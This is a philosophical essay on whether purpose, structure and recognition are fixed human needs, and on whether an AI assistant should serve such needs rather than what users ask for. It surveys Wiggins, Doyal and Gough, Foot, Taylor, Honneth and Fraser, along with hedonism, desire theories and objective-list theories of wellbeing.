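# Human needs for purpose, structure and recognition as a basis for AI design

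## What it means to call something a fixed human need

Designers of an AI assistant have to decide what it should aim to do. The obvious aim is to give people what they ask for, but some people propose that an assistant should serve what people need, even where they have not asked for it. They often name purpose, structure and recognition among the things that everybody needs. Philosophers, psychologists and development economists were arguing about such claims about human beings long before anyone built an AI assistant.

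Suppose a man lost his job in the spring and now asks an assistant every evening to choose him a film. The assistant chooses well and he enjoys the films. A designer may still think he lacks a reason to get up, a regular week and the respect of other people, and may want the assistant to steer him towards a training course. If the designer is right about what people need, the man is still being harmed despite his enjoyment. But the designer may have grown up in a country where jobs fill the week and mistaken that for human nature, in which case the assistant would be imposing the designer's customs on him.

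*Beyond Maslow's Pyramid* (Desmet and Fokkinga, 2020) opens with the designer Victor Papanek's 1971 complaint that much design serves passing wants, which fashion helps create, and neglects genuine needs. Papanek assumed that designers can tell wants from needs, but this is harder than it looks.

### Needs, wants and ends

A want depends on a person's state of mind, while a need depends on what would happen to the person without the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of young children, who often do not want to eat what they need. Philosophers usually write a claim of need as "A needs X in order to E", where A is a person, X a thing and E an end. For example, Mary needs a hat in order to avoid sunburn, and an arsonist needs a match in order to start a fire.

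An arsonist may need a match to start a fire, but that is no reason to give him one. From cases like this, the political philosopher Brian Barry concluded in 1965 that calling something a need doesn't by itself justify providing it. The justification depends on whether the purpose is worthwhile, so people should argue about the purpose and stop talking about needs. The philosopher David Wiggins disagreed. He held that in some uses, the word "need" already includes a purpose, which is to avoid harm. If somebody says that a baby needs a clean nappy, it would be odd to ask what for. A need of this basic kind is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not the person wants it.

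The reply answers only part of Barry's point, because harm has to be measured against some standard. Philosophers disagree widely about how good a life must be before falling short of it counts as harm. Elizabeth Anscombe held that people need whatever they require to flourish. David Miller sets the standard at a minimally decent life in the person's own society. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, draws on ordinary speech and finds a standard between these two. We ask what a friend is missing when we hear that they are not quite doing well, and we stop asking once we hear that things are going well. On this view, people need what brings their lives closer to going well, which is better than "decent" but short of bliss.

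Whether purpose and recognition count as needs depends heavily on the standard used. A person can live for years with little of either, so neither looks like a need if the standard is survival. Both easily qualify as needs for flourishing, but so do many other things. Anyone who claims that all human beings need purpose should therefore explain what people need it for.

Colton adds a complication about risk to Wiggins's analysis, on which a person needs something if they have it in every realistic future where they escape harm. Colton imagines a bomb with a 70% chance of going off. Anyone nearby plainly needs to keep away, yet in some futures a person who walks up to it is unharmed. People can therefore need protection from a danger that may never arrive, as they need seatbelts. If purpose is a need of this sort, one contented man without an aim does not refute the claim that people need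 it, because he may be lucky. But the claim is then about probabilities, and its defenders have to show how much lacking a purpose raises the risk of harm, and for whom.

### Needs and satisfiers

People once regarded refrigerators, central heating and internet access as luxuries and now call them needs. This is a well-known reason to doubt that human needs are fixed. Perhaps a need is only a want that a society has come to expect its members to satisfy.

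Calling a human need fixed usually means separating it from the ways of meeting it. The best-known version of this distinction is in *Human Scale Development* (Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation, 1989), a text on development policy in Latin America by the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef, with Antonio Elizalde and Martín Hopenhayn. It lists nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. Everything else is a satisfier, meaning a particular way of meeting a need. Even food and shelter are satisfiers, because the need behind them is subsistence. On this view, the needs stay the same in every culture and period, and only the satisfiers change. For example, one person meets the need for recreation by listening to music, while another has to go walking in the mountains.

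A satisfier can meet several needs at once. A mother who breast-feeds her baby, for example, meets its needs for subsistence, protection, affection and identity. *Human Scale Development* (Max-Neef, Elizalde and Hopenhayn, 1991), the book version of the text, has a table of examples that lists work under five of the nine needs: subsistence, protection, participation, creation and identity. This helps with the case of the man and his films. Losing a job may leave five of his needs less well met, which would explain why the loss can be so bad. It would still not follow that he needs a job, because other satisfiers might meet those five needs. The psychologist Marie Jahoda's list of what a job provides besides pay, which includes a time structure and a status, can be read the same way.

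The distinction between needs and satisfiers also resolves a puzzle in the philosophy of need. Colton describes a person in shorts and a T-shirt who wakes at sunset in the desert and needs a campfire, warm clothes, or a dune buggy to drive to safety. Wiggins's analysis counts none of these as a need, because any of the others would do. It counts only something very general, such as whatever will keep the person warm or take them out of danger. Colton treats this as a fault, because in ordinary speech we say that the person needs the campfire. But the result is useful to a designer. The general thing is the need, the campfire and the clothes are satisfiers, and an argument that establishes the need does not establish that any particular satisfier is required.

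A pseudo-satisfier gives a person the feeling of having met a need without meeting it. According to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation text, it may eventually make the need impossible to meet, and people usually come to it through advertising or other persuasion. The book's examples include status symbols, which it lists under the need for identity. A man might buy an expensive watch so that his colleagues will think well of him, and feel respected when he wears it even though their opinion of him hasn't changed.

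An assistant that praises every draft its user writes could be a pseudo-satisfier of this kind. Whether it is one depends on facts about the user's life that cannot be judged from how pleasant the praise feels. The table of pseudo-satisfiers in *Human Scale Development* also includes charity, fashions and formal democracy, but gives no measurements to support any of the entries. It is easy to call something a pseudo-satisfier because one disapproves of it. The definition suggests a fair test, which is to follow the people who rely on the thing and see whether they still suffer the harm that comes from the unmet need.

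### Purpose, structure and recognition

A person has purpose when they have aims they find worth pursuing. These aims often include being useful to others, but they don't have to. A chess player may have a strong purpose and be of little use to anybody. Desmet and Fokkinga distinguish the need for a sense of what makes life meaningful from the need to see that one's actions contribute to something, which they call impact.

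Structure is a predictable order in a person's time and surroundings. A school timetable, a weekly market and a dog's daily walk at seven all provide it.

Recognition is being respected or esteemed by others whose regard matters to the person. A student may value a teacher's compliment on an essay very differently from a stranger's. Respect differs from esteem because everyone in a village can respect everyone else, but they cannot all be its most admired inhabitant. Desmet and Fokkinga group respect and appreciation with prestige and popularity under recognition, and they fold in older concepts such as authority and superiority. If people need superiority, no society can meet that need for all its members.

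### Four senses of "fixed"

People who call a need fixed may mean any of four things:

- The need is universal: everyone has it.
- The need is lasting: it survives changes of circumstance.
- The need is unsubstitutable: other goods cannot make up for its absence.
- The need is independent of desire: going without harms even those who do not want the thing.

A need can be fixed in some ways and not in others. Every newborn needs somebody to feed it, regardless of what it thinks, but that need ends within a few years. A person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin for life, whether or not they want it, and nothing else can replace it, but most people do not need to inject insulin. Miller gives the example of literacy. In a technologically advanced society, people need to read in order to live decently, even if they have no wish to learn, but in other societies they do not. Miller therefore distinguishes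 basic needs, which hold in any society, from societal needs, which hold in a particular one.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes needs that depend on desire from needs that don't. An addict cannot get rid of the craving for a drug and suffers real harm without the drug. This need is serious, but it exists because of the craving. A sick person would need medicine even without any desire.

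To call a need unsubstitutable is to say that satisfying a different need cannot make up for it. Satisfiers of the same need can often replace each other, as the campfire and the warm clothes can. Desmet and Fokkinga use a comparison with vitamins, borrowed from the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener, in which plenty of one does not remove the requirement for another. For example, a lonely person who throws himself into his work gets better at it but stays lonely in the long run.

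Purpose, structure and recognition could each be fixed in some of these senses and not in others. Purpose might be universal, in that everyone's life goes better with it, and still be substitutable, if people with enough friends and pleasures came to no harm without aims. A person might need structure for a year after a bereavement and then be able to do without it. Each sense requires different evidence. Comparisons between countries help show whether a need is universal but are little help in showing whether it is lasting. To test that, researchers have to follow the same people through a change in their lives. Testing whether a need is independent of desire means finding people who do not care for the thing and seeing how they fare without it.

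Whether a need counts as fixed also depends on how it is worded. If structure means any regularity at all, including sleeping at night, then very likely everyone needs it, but the designer has learned almost nothing. If it means fixed hours on five days a week, it is a satisfier, or one way of meeting a need, and plenty of people have lived without it.

### What the lists disagree about

Researchers disagree about whether purpose, structure and recognition are basic needs. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan include only three needs in their self-determination theory: autonomy, competence and relatedness. The philosopher David Braybrooke drew up a longer list by asking what people must have to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers.

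| List | Purpose | Structure | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desmet and Fokkinga, thirteen needs for designers | A fundamental need | One part of comfort, and not fundamental | A fundamental need |
| *Human Scale Development*, nine needs | No entry | Habits and social rhythms, as satisfiers of identity | Respect, as a satisfier of affection and participation |
| Braybrooke | No entry | No entry | A basic need, together with social acceptance |
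| Self-determination theory, three needs | No entry | A support for competence | No entry |

Some of this disagreement is only about how finely to divide needs into categories. Desmet and Fokkinga compare this to sorting drinking vessels: a waiter separates wine glasses from teacups, while a recycling plant separates clear glass from coloured glass. They cite lists of as many as 161 needs, but settled on thirteen categories for their own purpose, which was to give designers ideas.

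A more serious difference concerns which needs derive from others. Desmet and Fokkinga use Deci and Ryan's definition of a need, an innate requirement for psychological growth, integrity and wellbeing, but list thirteen needs where Deci and Ryan list three, so the definition cannot explain their disagreement. One of Desmet and Fokkinga's five tests is that a fundamental need must not derive from another need, and they judge that purpose passes. A defender of the shorter list could reply that an aim does people good because they chose it, get better at it and share it with others, which satisfies their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Self-determination theory similarly treats structure, such as clear expectations and useful feedback, as a way to help people feel competent rather than as a need in itself.

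Purpose and recognition are on the longer list, but this is weaker evidence that they are fixed needs than one might hope. Desmet and Fokkinga arrived at their thirteen needs by reading six existing lists, grouping the entries and arguing until they agreed. They did not test the needs by depriving anyone of anything or by following people who went without. Two of the six are lists of human values, which are good evidence of what people want but not necessarily of what they need. The five tests also do not cover all four senses of "fixed". The first requires a need to be universal, but none requires it to be lasting, and the paper cites theories on which the importance of particular needs shifts with age.

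Deciding whether a need is universal takes a lot of judgement, as the case of transcendence shows. Desmet and Fokkinga include it, along with spiritual life, among the older concepts that make up purpose, which they treat as universal. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation text leaves transcendence out as not yet universal, but expects it to become so. The text says the evidence is too thin to establish with certainty that any of its nine needs is constant across history and culture, and it appeals to common sense for most of them.

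Absence from a list also proves little. None of the lists includes toothbrushes, yet people need them to keep their teeth healthy. Similarly, a person might suffer badly from an unstructured week even if structure matters only because it supports competence or comfort. The remedy depends on whether structure is a need in its own right. If it is, the man with the films has to have some, and an assistant that serves his needs should help him find it. If structure is a support for competence, he may do as well with a craft he practises at all hours, and a timetable that teaches him nothing will not help him.

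## Philosophical arguments that all humans share certain needs

Several philosophers have tried to prove that all human beings have certain needs, whatever their culture or desires. David Wiggins argues from what people need to avoid serious harm, Len Doyal and Ian Gough from what a person needs to act at all, and Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson from the kind of living thing a human being is. These arguments work well for food and sleep, but less well for purpose, structure and recognition.

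### Avoiding serious harm

Wiggins's argument, in his essay *Claims of Need*, runs roughly like this:

1. A person needs whatever they must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want it.
2. Some things are like this for everybody, because of laws of nature, unchangeable features of the environment or the human constitution.
3. Therefore everybody has some needs in common.

Few people will dispute that all humans share certain needs, since everybody needs water. It is harder to decide which other needs belong on the list. Wiggins offers some distinctions for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. He separates how bad it would be to go without something from how urgent it is to get it. A slow vitamin deficiency, for example, can ruin someone's health without being urgent. He calls a need "entrenched" if little can be done to change it. He reserves the name "vital"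 for needs that are bad to leave unmet, entrenched and hard to meet with a substitute, and he thinks these are the ones that matter morally.

The planning of motorways around London in the late 1960s led Wiggins to defend the importance of needs, as Brandon recounts in *The Philosophy of Need*. Planners talked as if people needed the motorways. Wiggins replied that the lasting need is for access to the places people often use, which a city can provide in other ways, such as by putting shops nearer. He also wanted a principle under which it is unjust to sacrifice one citizen's vital needs to the mere desires of a larger number.

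On Wiggins's account, anyone who calls purpose a vital need would have to show that people without it come to serious harm, that they cannot adapt to its absence and that nothing else makes up for it. These are empirical claims, which an analysis of the word "need" cannot establish.

Structure raises a more technical problem. Colton points out that Wiggins's test covers only the futures in which a person escapes harm, so it counts as needs some things that make no difference to anyone. It implies, for example, that you need every animal born a thousand years from now to be identical to itself, because that will be so whatever happens. Structure in its loosest sense also passes the test, because everyone has some of it, whether they are doing well or badly. Colton therefore requires that a person's life would go better with the thing than without it. To meet this requirement, a defender of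 structure has to describe a kind of order that some people lack and show that lacking it makes their lives worse.

Colton also objects that Wiggins's account can make a need depend on harm at a single moment. If you have a dental appointment tomorrow, you can avoid pain tomorrow only by skipping it, but it would be odd to say that you need to skip it. Similarly, a student may spend an unhappy year without an aim after leaving school and choose a better career as a result. The year was bad while it lasted, but it doesn't follow that she needed an aim then.

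Wiggins's account gives recognition more support than one might expect. He quotes Adam Smith, who counted as a necessity anything that custom makes it indecent for respectable people, even of the lowest rank, to be without. Smith's example was a linen shirt, which a labourer of his day would have been ashamed to go without in public. The shirt is a satisfier of the need to appear among other people without shame. Wiggins also discusses King Lear, who gives up his throne but wants to keep a hundred knights. Wiggins says that there is no human need for a hundred knights, but that an abdicated king in Lear's position needed them. This makes recognition look like a real need, though what it requires depends heavily on who a person has been.

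Brandon agrees with Barry, rather than Wiggins, that the word "need" does not already include a purpose. He thinks that speakers often leave the purpose unstated, and that listeners then assume it is survival or the avoidance of harm. The planners who said Londoners needed more motorways could not seriously have believed that people would perish without them. They probably meant that people could not otherwise carry on living much as they already did. Leaving the purpose unstated also helps mean-minded officials, who can take it to be bare survival and dismiss nearly anything by asking whether people really need it.

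Failing to state what a need is for also makes it easy to confuse different claims about purpose. Someone may know only that people need purpose to fit into a society organised around careers, yet believe they have shown that human beings need it to stay well.

### Being able to act at all

Doyal and Gough (1991), in *Physical Health and Autonomy*, a chapter of their book *A Theory of Human Need*, do fill in the blank. They define serious harm as a fundamental and sustained impairment of a person's social participation. Gough (2003), in *Lists and thresholds*, retraces the argument that leads from this definition to a set of needs. It has four main steps:

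1. In every time and place, people pursue their goals by taking part in some form of social life.
2. Serious harm is whatever fundamentally disables a person from doing so.
3. Nobody can act, or be responsible for acting, without a living body and the mental competence to deliberate and choose.
4. Therefore everybody needs physical health and autonomy, whatever else they value.

The argument is attractive because it does not require agreement about the good life. A monk and a stockbroker want very different things, but neither can pursue them while delirious with fever. On this definition of serious harm, anxiety and unhappiness do not count in themselves, so whether a man enjoys his evening films or is bored by them would not show whether he is seriously harmed.

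Doyal and Gough argue that autonomy depends on a person's mental and emotional capacities, their understanding of their own culture, and their opportunities to do things that their society regards as significant. The capacities include being able to form aims, having enough confidence to want to act, and seeing one's actions as one's own. Severe depression undermines these capacities. Doyal and Gough acknowledge that cultures interpret depression very differently, but find a common core of disabling symptoms, including hopelessness, indecisiveness, a sense of futility and lack of energy.

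This brings them close to calling purpose a basic need. But they start with people who already have goals and work out what those people require, so their argument cannot show that people need to have goals, only that they need to be *able* to form them. A depressed woman who cannot see the point of doing anything lacks autonomy and is suffering serious harm, while a contented man who could take up a project but would rather not has everything the argument shows he needs.

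Health and autonomy are very general, so Doyal and Gough add eleven "intermediate needs" that contribute to them. Roughly speaking, six of these, including clean water and protective housing, serve health. The other five serve autonomy: a secure childhood, significant primary relationships, physical security, economic security and appropriate education. The list has no separate entry for purpose, structure or recognition.

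Braybrooke counted sexual activity as a basic need, but Doyal and Gough leave it off their list because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without it. A fixed weekly timetable would fail the same test, since many people work irregular hours and stay well. Esteem would fail too if even a few hermits are healthy and competent. But the test also seems to exclude some needs that are on the list, such as a secure childhood and close relationships. Some people come through a frightening childhood with their health and judgement intact, and hermits have no close relationships. The inconsistency may arise because Gough describes the criterion in two ways. In one sentence, a thing qualifies if it contributes to health and autonomy in every culture, and in another, only if it is universally necessary for them. Recognition has a fair chance of meeting the weaker condition but very little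 chance of meeting the stronger one.

Gough compares his list with Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, and places her entry on the social bases of self-respect beside the mental and emotional capacities that make up autonomy. This suggests that recognition supports autonomy, as structure supports competence in self-determination theory. On this view, contempt harms people because those who constantly face it may lose the confidence to act.

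Soper's review of Doyal and Gough's *A Theory of Human Need*, published under the same title, sets out a dilemma that critics raise against all such theories. A very abstract description of needs has little political use, but adding factual detail increases the risk of mistaking one culture's habits for human nature. Doyal and Gough respond by looking for properties that satisfiers, the things that meet a need, share in every culture. Cuisines differ, but nearly all foods contain calories, which researchers can count in any country. Dwellings differ too, but all keep out the weather to some extent. Their answer is a good one for food and housing, but Doyal and Gough identify no comparable property for recognition, and it is hard to think of one. A bow, a salary and a seat near the fire may each convey respect, but only to people who know the custom.

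Gough later described needs as satiable, meaning that a person can have enough of what they need. Respect fits this description, since a person whom everyone treats as an equal does not obviously need more of it. Esteem that depends on ranking above other people does not fit well, because when one person moves up, the others have a reason to try to move up too.

Doyal and Gough also argue that people are entitled to have their needs met. A society that imposes duties on its members assumes that they can perform them, so it would be inconsistent to withhold what they need to do so. For instance, a school that expects a child to learn cannot consistently let him come to class hungry. But this argument is weakest for people from whom nobody expects anything. They may feel the lack of purpose most, yet they cannot claim help on the ground that they have duties to perform.

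### Living as a human being

A houseplant has no goals, but it needs water. McLeod (2014), in *Absolute Biological Needs*, calls needs that do not depend on anyone's goals "absolute needs". If humans have such needs, a person might need purpose even if it served none of their goals. Foot and Thompson offer a theory of living things under which this would make sense.

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) and Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, explain the theory, which Foot published in 2001 as *Natural Goodness*. The argument goes as follows:

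1. To describe something as alive, we have to see it as a member of a species with a characteristic way of living.
2. General statements such as "cats have four legs" and "cherry trees bloom in spring" describe that way of living.
3. An individual that does not match a true statement of this kind has a natural defect.
4. Human beings also have a characteristic way of living, so a human life can be defective in some respect whatever the person thinks of it.

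Thompson illustrates the opening step with cell division. A bacterium reproduces when it divides, but when a cell in a condor divides, the condor is only growing or maintaining itself. The physical process is much the same, so we cannot tell which is happening without knowing what sort of creature is involved.

Thompson holds that general statements of this kind can be true of a species even when most of its members don't match them. For example, it is true that acorns grow into oaks, even though most acorns rot or feed squirrels. The theory appeals to people who believe in universal needs, because even millions of contented drifters would not refute the claim that human beings live by pursuing worthwhile aims.

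Thompson also allows for cultural differences. He treats the power to speak as belonging to human beings as a species, and particular languages such as Finnish and Old Irish as products of history. He thinks the power to act for reasons is similar, and that a human being who never develops it has a defect. This resembles the distinction between needs and satisfiers, since the general power belongs to the species but the way people exercise it depends on their society.

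Acting for reasons, however, is much less than having a purpose. A man who picks a comedy because he thinks it will cheer him up is acting for a reason. Showing that he needs more than this would require a richer claim about human beings, perhaps that they devote themselves to long-term aims. Thompson admits that such claims have little outside support. Foot believed that human beings characteristically act on considerations of justice, benevolence and prudence. Thompson thinks we know this as creatures who already reason this way, rather than from close study of human life, and that at some level our confidence in it has no further ground.

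That may be acceptable for justice, which very few people regard as optional, but it is risky for purpose and structure. People who grew up in a hard-working town are likely to find it obvious that an aimless life is defective, and a designer from that town would feel the same certainty whether it came from human nature or from growing up there.

In a 1977 paper on euthanasia, Foot asked when life is still a good to the person living it. She set a modest standard, requiring at least a minimum of some basic goods. These include not being driven to work far beyond one's capacity, having the support of a family or community, more or less satisfying one's hunger, having hopes for the future and being able to lie down to rest at night. Hope, rest and community support have something in common with purpose, structure and recognition respectively, but one can hope for good weather without pursuing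 any aim, and a family can support a member whom nobody admires. Foot also thought that a life spent chasing wealth or fame at the expense of good relationships is wasted, so she did not think that more esteem always makes a life better.

### The objection from biology

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1986 that the idea of human nature is incompatible with Darwin's theory. An essence, in the traditional sense, is a set of features that all members of a kind and nothing else have, and that explains why they are as they are. Gold has something like an essence, because every gold atom has 79 protons, but species don't, because their members vary and natural selection works on the variation. Over many generations, almost any feature may disappear. A child born without some common human trait is still human, because her parents are. A review of Maria Kronfeldner's book *What's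 Left of Human Nature* lists two ideas that biology has given us reason to reject: a common human essence, and features that all humans and no other species have.

Ramsey (2023) notes in *Human Nature* that some philosophers infer that if humans have no essence, they have no nature. Others, including Edouard Machery, look for a different kind of nature. Machery argues in *Plea for human nature* that one important notion of human nature is compatible with evolutionary biology. On this notion, human nature consists of the traits that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. It includes walking on two legs, although some people cannot walk. Even if everybody believes that water is wet, that belief is not part of human nature, because people learn it from experience.

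Machery's definition could well include a wish for the good opinion of others, if that wish is widespread and evolution produced it. It would exclude the seven-day week, however widespread, because evolution did not produce it. But his reply to Hull succeeds by describing only what most people are like. An argument about needs must also show how someone who is different will fare, and that description alone cannot show this.

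A trait can be common among humans without being something they need. Most people grow wisdom teeth because of how the species evolved, but people who never grow them avoid a good deal of toothache. Being left-handed is also unusual, and it is mostly a minor inconvenience. Most people also produce insulin, and those who do not will die without treatment. We know that lacking insulin is bad because we have seen what happens to people who lack it, and we learn very little from how common the trait is. Nor does the fact that a trait was selected for show that people need it, because selection favours traits that help creatures leave descendants. Constant worry about their standing may have helped our ancestors do that while making them miserable.

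Foot and Thompson can reply that they never relied on frequencies, and that variation alone does not refute a statement about how a species lives. But then they must explain what makes such a statement true. Neither frequency nor reproductive success can explain it, because the first would count people without wisdom teeth as defective and the second would count people who choose to remain childless as defective. If the answer is that a trait belongs on the list when people fare badly without it, the theory needs evidence of harm as much as Wiggins's does. Even a real defect may do little harm to the individual, since a well-cared-for three-legged cat can have an excellent life.

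According to *Revisiting Hull's Hullabaloo on the Question of Human Nature*, Hull also claimed that human nature would have no ethical significance even if it existed. That seems too strong. If evolution has left nearly everyone unable to bear complete isolation, a prison governor ought to know it, because isolation makes prisoners suffer. This inability would matter ethically just as much if it came from their upbringing.

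### Recognition as a need and as justice

Of the three supposed needs, recognition has the most developed philosophical case. In his 1992 essay *The Politics of Recognition*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor calls it a vital human need. He argues that people need some understanding of who they are, and that they develop it with others. They learn the language for it from other people, and they define themselves in conversation, and sometimes in conflict, with those who matter to them. If the people around them reflect back a demeaning picture, they may come to accept it. Taylor concludes that misrecognition can do damage, for example when women in a patriarchal society come to think little of themselves and so fail to take new opportunities.

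The argument is strongest for children, who have no other source for a first picture of themselves, and weaker for adults, who may have formed a secure picture long ago. Taylor thinks people continue the conversation all their lives, even with parents who have died. He extends this to the hermit, who addresses God, and to the solitary artist, who addresses a future audience. This preserves the claim that everyone needs recognition. But if an audience that does not yet exist can provide recognition, almost nobody lacks it, and the claim no longer helps us identify whom to worry about.

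The German philosopher Axel Honneth divides recognition into three forms in *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992). He draws on Hegel and the social psychologist George Herbert Mead, and connects each form with a way people relate to themselves.

| Form of recognition | What it supports | How others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Love, from family and friends | Self-confidence: trust in one's own needs and feelings | Physical abuse, such as torture or rape |
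| Rights, from the law and fellow citizens | Self-respect: seeing oneself as a responsible equal | Exclusion from rights that others have |
| Esteem, for one's abilities and contribution | Self-esteem: seeing one's abilities as valuable | Contempt for one's way of life |

Some of these forms are better candidates for a fixed need than others. Love has the best claim to be universal, at least in childhood, and Doyal and Gough also allow for it among their intermediate needs. Equal legal rights are comparatively recent, and Honneth treats the separation of rights from social rank as a modern development. Esteem depends on what a society values, which has changed over time. The man who has lost his job may still have his family's love and all his legal rights, but he has probably lost esteem, which has the weakest claim to be a fixed need.

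The American philosopher Nancy Fraser thinks that Taylor and Honneth tie recognition too closely to psychology. In *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003), a book-length exchange with Honneth, she describes misrecognition as an injustice of status. It occurs when institutions treat some people as worth less than others and so prevent them from taking part in social life as equals. A police force that stops people because of their race does this. So does a marriage law that excludes same-sex couples, and it wrongs them even if they are proud and happy.

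Fraser has good reasons to leave psychological effects out of the definition. If the wrong were damaged self-esteem, people who bore an insult well would have no grounds for complaint. It might also seem that the remedy is to repair the victims, when the institution should change. And some people get their self-esteem from looking down on others. A poor white man in a racist society may feel better about himself because he believes he outranks his black neighbours, and he would lose that comfort under equality. On Fraser's view, he has no claim to keep it, because people are entitled only to a fair chance of earning esteem.

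Honneth can answer that Fraser's account leaves out much of what people suffer. A widower whose children never ring may be badly hurt although no institution has ranked him below anyone. Fraser can accept that he is hurt while denying that this is an injustice of status. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what a theory of recognition is for. Finding out whether recognition is a human need requires asking what happens to the widower, which Fraser's theory was not designed to answer. But it is often possible to work out what society owes people without knowing this. For example, a benefits office that treats every claimant as a suspected cheat should stop, even if the claimants have learned not to mind.

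## Theories of wellbeing and the capability approach

To harm someone is to make their life go worse, so the claim that people need purpose to avoid harm depends on a view of what makes a life go well. Philosophers call how well a life goes for the person living it "wellbeing". They disagree about what wellbeing consists of, and so about whether purpose, structure and recognition matter in themselves or only for their effects.

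Imagine a recluse who lives in a cottage on a small inheritance. She sits in the garden, listens to the radio and watches the birds. She has no projects, she eats and sleeps when she feels like it, and nobody admires her. She has been content for years.

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. A complete theory has to identify what is good for people and explain why. Two philosophers may agree that watching birds is good for a recluse, though one thinks this is because she enjoys it and the other because she wants to do it. If she wants something she won't enjoy, they will disagree about whether it is good for her.

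### Hedonism

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the simplest version, valued a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. On this view, purpose, structure and recognition matter only if they increase pleasure or reduce pain. Regular hours may help a person sleep, and praise is usually pleasant, but someone who enjoys herself just as much without them loses nothing. A recluse who enjoys her life is therefore doing well, unless a project would make her happier or her isolation will make her miserable when she is old.

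The paradox of hedonism gives hedonists a special reason to recommend purposes. People who consciously try to maximise their own pleasure tend to get less of it, because they cannot lose themselves in a game while checking how much they are enjoying it. They would do better to care about the game. But the recluse doesn't seem to have this problem, since she watches birds because they interest her.

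One objection to Bentham is that he treats no kind of pleasure as better than another. Suppose you could have either eighty years of a fulfilling human life or the life of a barely conscious oyster, which feels a very faint pleasure for as long as you like. If only duration and intensity count, a long enough oyster life is better. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by saying that some pleasures are higher in quality, and that people who have experienced both kinds can tell which. This test might count against the recluse, if people who have known both a quiet garden and an absorbing career prefer the career. But Mill also said that nobility makes a pleasure more valuable, and critics reply that he was then valuing something besides pleasantness, so he was no longer a hedonist.

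The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. The machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel and hearing the applause, and you would not know that you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake, because people want to do things as well as experience doing them. The machine is a perfect pseudo-satisfier of purpose and recognition, because its user feels purposeful and admired but has written nothing and has no readers. A hedonist has to say that this user is missing nothing, and has to say the same of someone who lives happily on an assistant's flattery, provided the happiness lasts.

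Hedonists can reply that our reluctance to plug in is a useful habit, because people who believe that real achievements matter get more pleasure from pursuing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after a brief look at this one thought experiment. The objection also does not apply to the recluse, who watches real birds and is not deceived, so critics who think she is badly off need a different argument.

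### Desire theories

Desire theorists hold that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. Much of the view's influence comes from economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which people reveal by their choices. A desire is satisfied, in this sense, when the thing wanted happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Someone who wants to write a great novel therefore doesn't get what he wants from the experience machine.

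Desire theory gives real recognition more importance than hedonism does, at least for people who want it. Suppose a teacher wants his colleagues' respect and believes he has it, while they laugh at him behind his back. A hedonist would say he loses nothing as long as he never finds out and they treat him no worse, but a desire theorist would say he is already worse off. According to desire theory, a teacher who does not care what his colleagues think loses nothing when they laugh at him. Purpose, structure and recognition are, on this view, good for people who want them, and good for others only if they lead to something else those people want.

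The simplest desire theory counts only present desires, so it implies that a recluse who doesn't want purpose, structure or recognition is doing well. But this theory is wrong in other cases. An angry boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger. He would obviously be better off putting the gun down. Desire theorists can answer that wellbeing depends on how far a person satisfies their desires over a whole life.

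Derek Parfit argued that adding up a person's satisfied desires doesn't measure their wellbeing. He imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, and severe suffering if the craving goes unmet. An addict could satisfy thousands of extra desires, yet this gives nobody a reason to start taking the drug. So desire theorists may give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, such as not being an addict.

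Even desires about a whole life can come from ignorance. For example, an orphan has trained as a monk since early childhood, and someone offers him work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what such a life would be like, though he might well have been happier as a gardener. On the informed-desire theory, the best life for him is the one he would want if he knew all the relevant facts.

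Whether the recluse resembles the monk depends on her past. If she worked as a barrister for twenty years and then left, she knows what she has given up. If her parents raised her in the cottage and she has never had a friend or finished a piece of work, her wanting nothing else is much weaker evidence of what is good for her. But according to the encyclopedia, a desire theorist should still say that she benefits only from things she actually wants. Suppose she would want to join the village choir if she had heard it sing. Enrolling her now would satisfy no desire she has. Anyone who thinks it would still benefit her holds an objective-list theory and uses informed desires to find out what is good for people.

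The theory therefore gives other people a reason to inform her, but only about facts that are not value judgements. They can tell her that the choir meets on Thursdays and that most newcomers stay. If they told her that a life without projects is wasted, they would be making a judgement that the theory leaves to her.

John Rawls described a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her, provided she is not neurotic, while others think the case refutes the theory that wellbeing consists in satisfying informed desires. She has a purpose, but these critics think it is worthless. If they are right, an AI assistant would have to help people find aims that they care about and that are also good.

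Aristotle thought that we want things because we believe they are good, rather than the other way round. A poet who wants recognition usually thinks her poems deserve it. If she won a prize and then learned that the committee had confused her with somebody else, she would still have the prize, but not the recognition for her poems that made her want it.

### Objective-list theories

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in ways that pleasure and satisfied desires do not explain. They can count purpose and recognition as good in themselves. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon includes personal relations and success in one's rational aims among the things that make a life good. The psychologist Martin Seligman suggests positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Both include something like purpose, but neither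 lists recognition separately. Structure is harder to fit in because it looks more like a means to the other goods. If two people have the same friends, achievements and pleasures, and one of them also keeps regular hours, it is difficult to see why that person's life is better.

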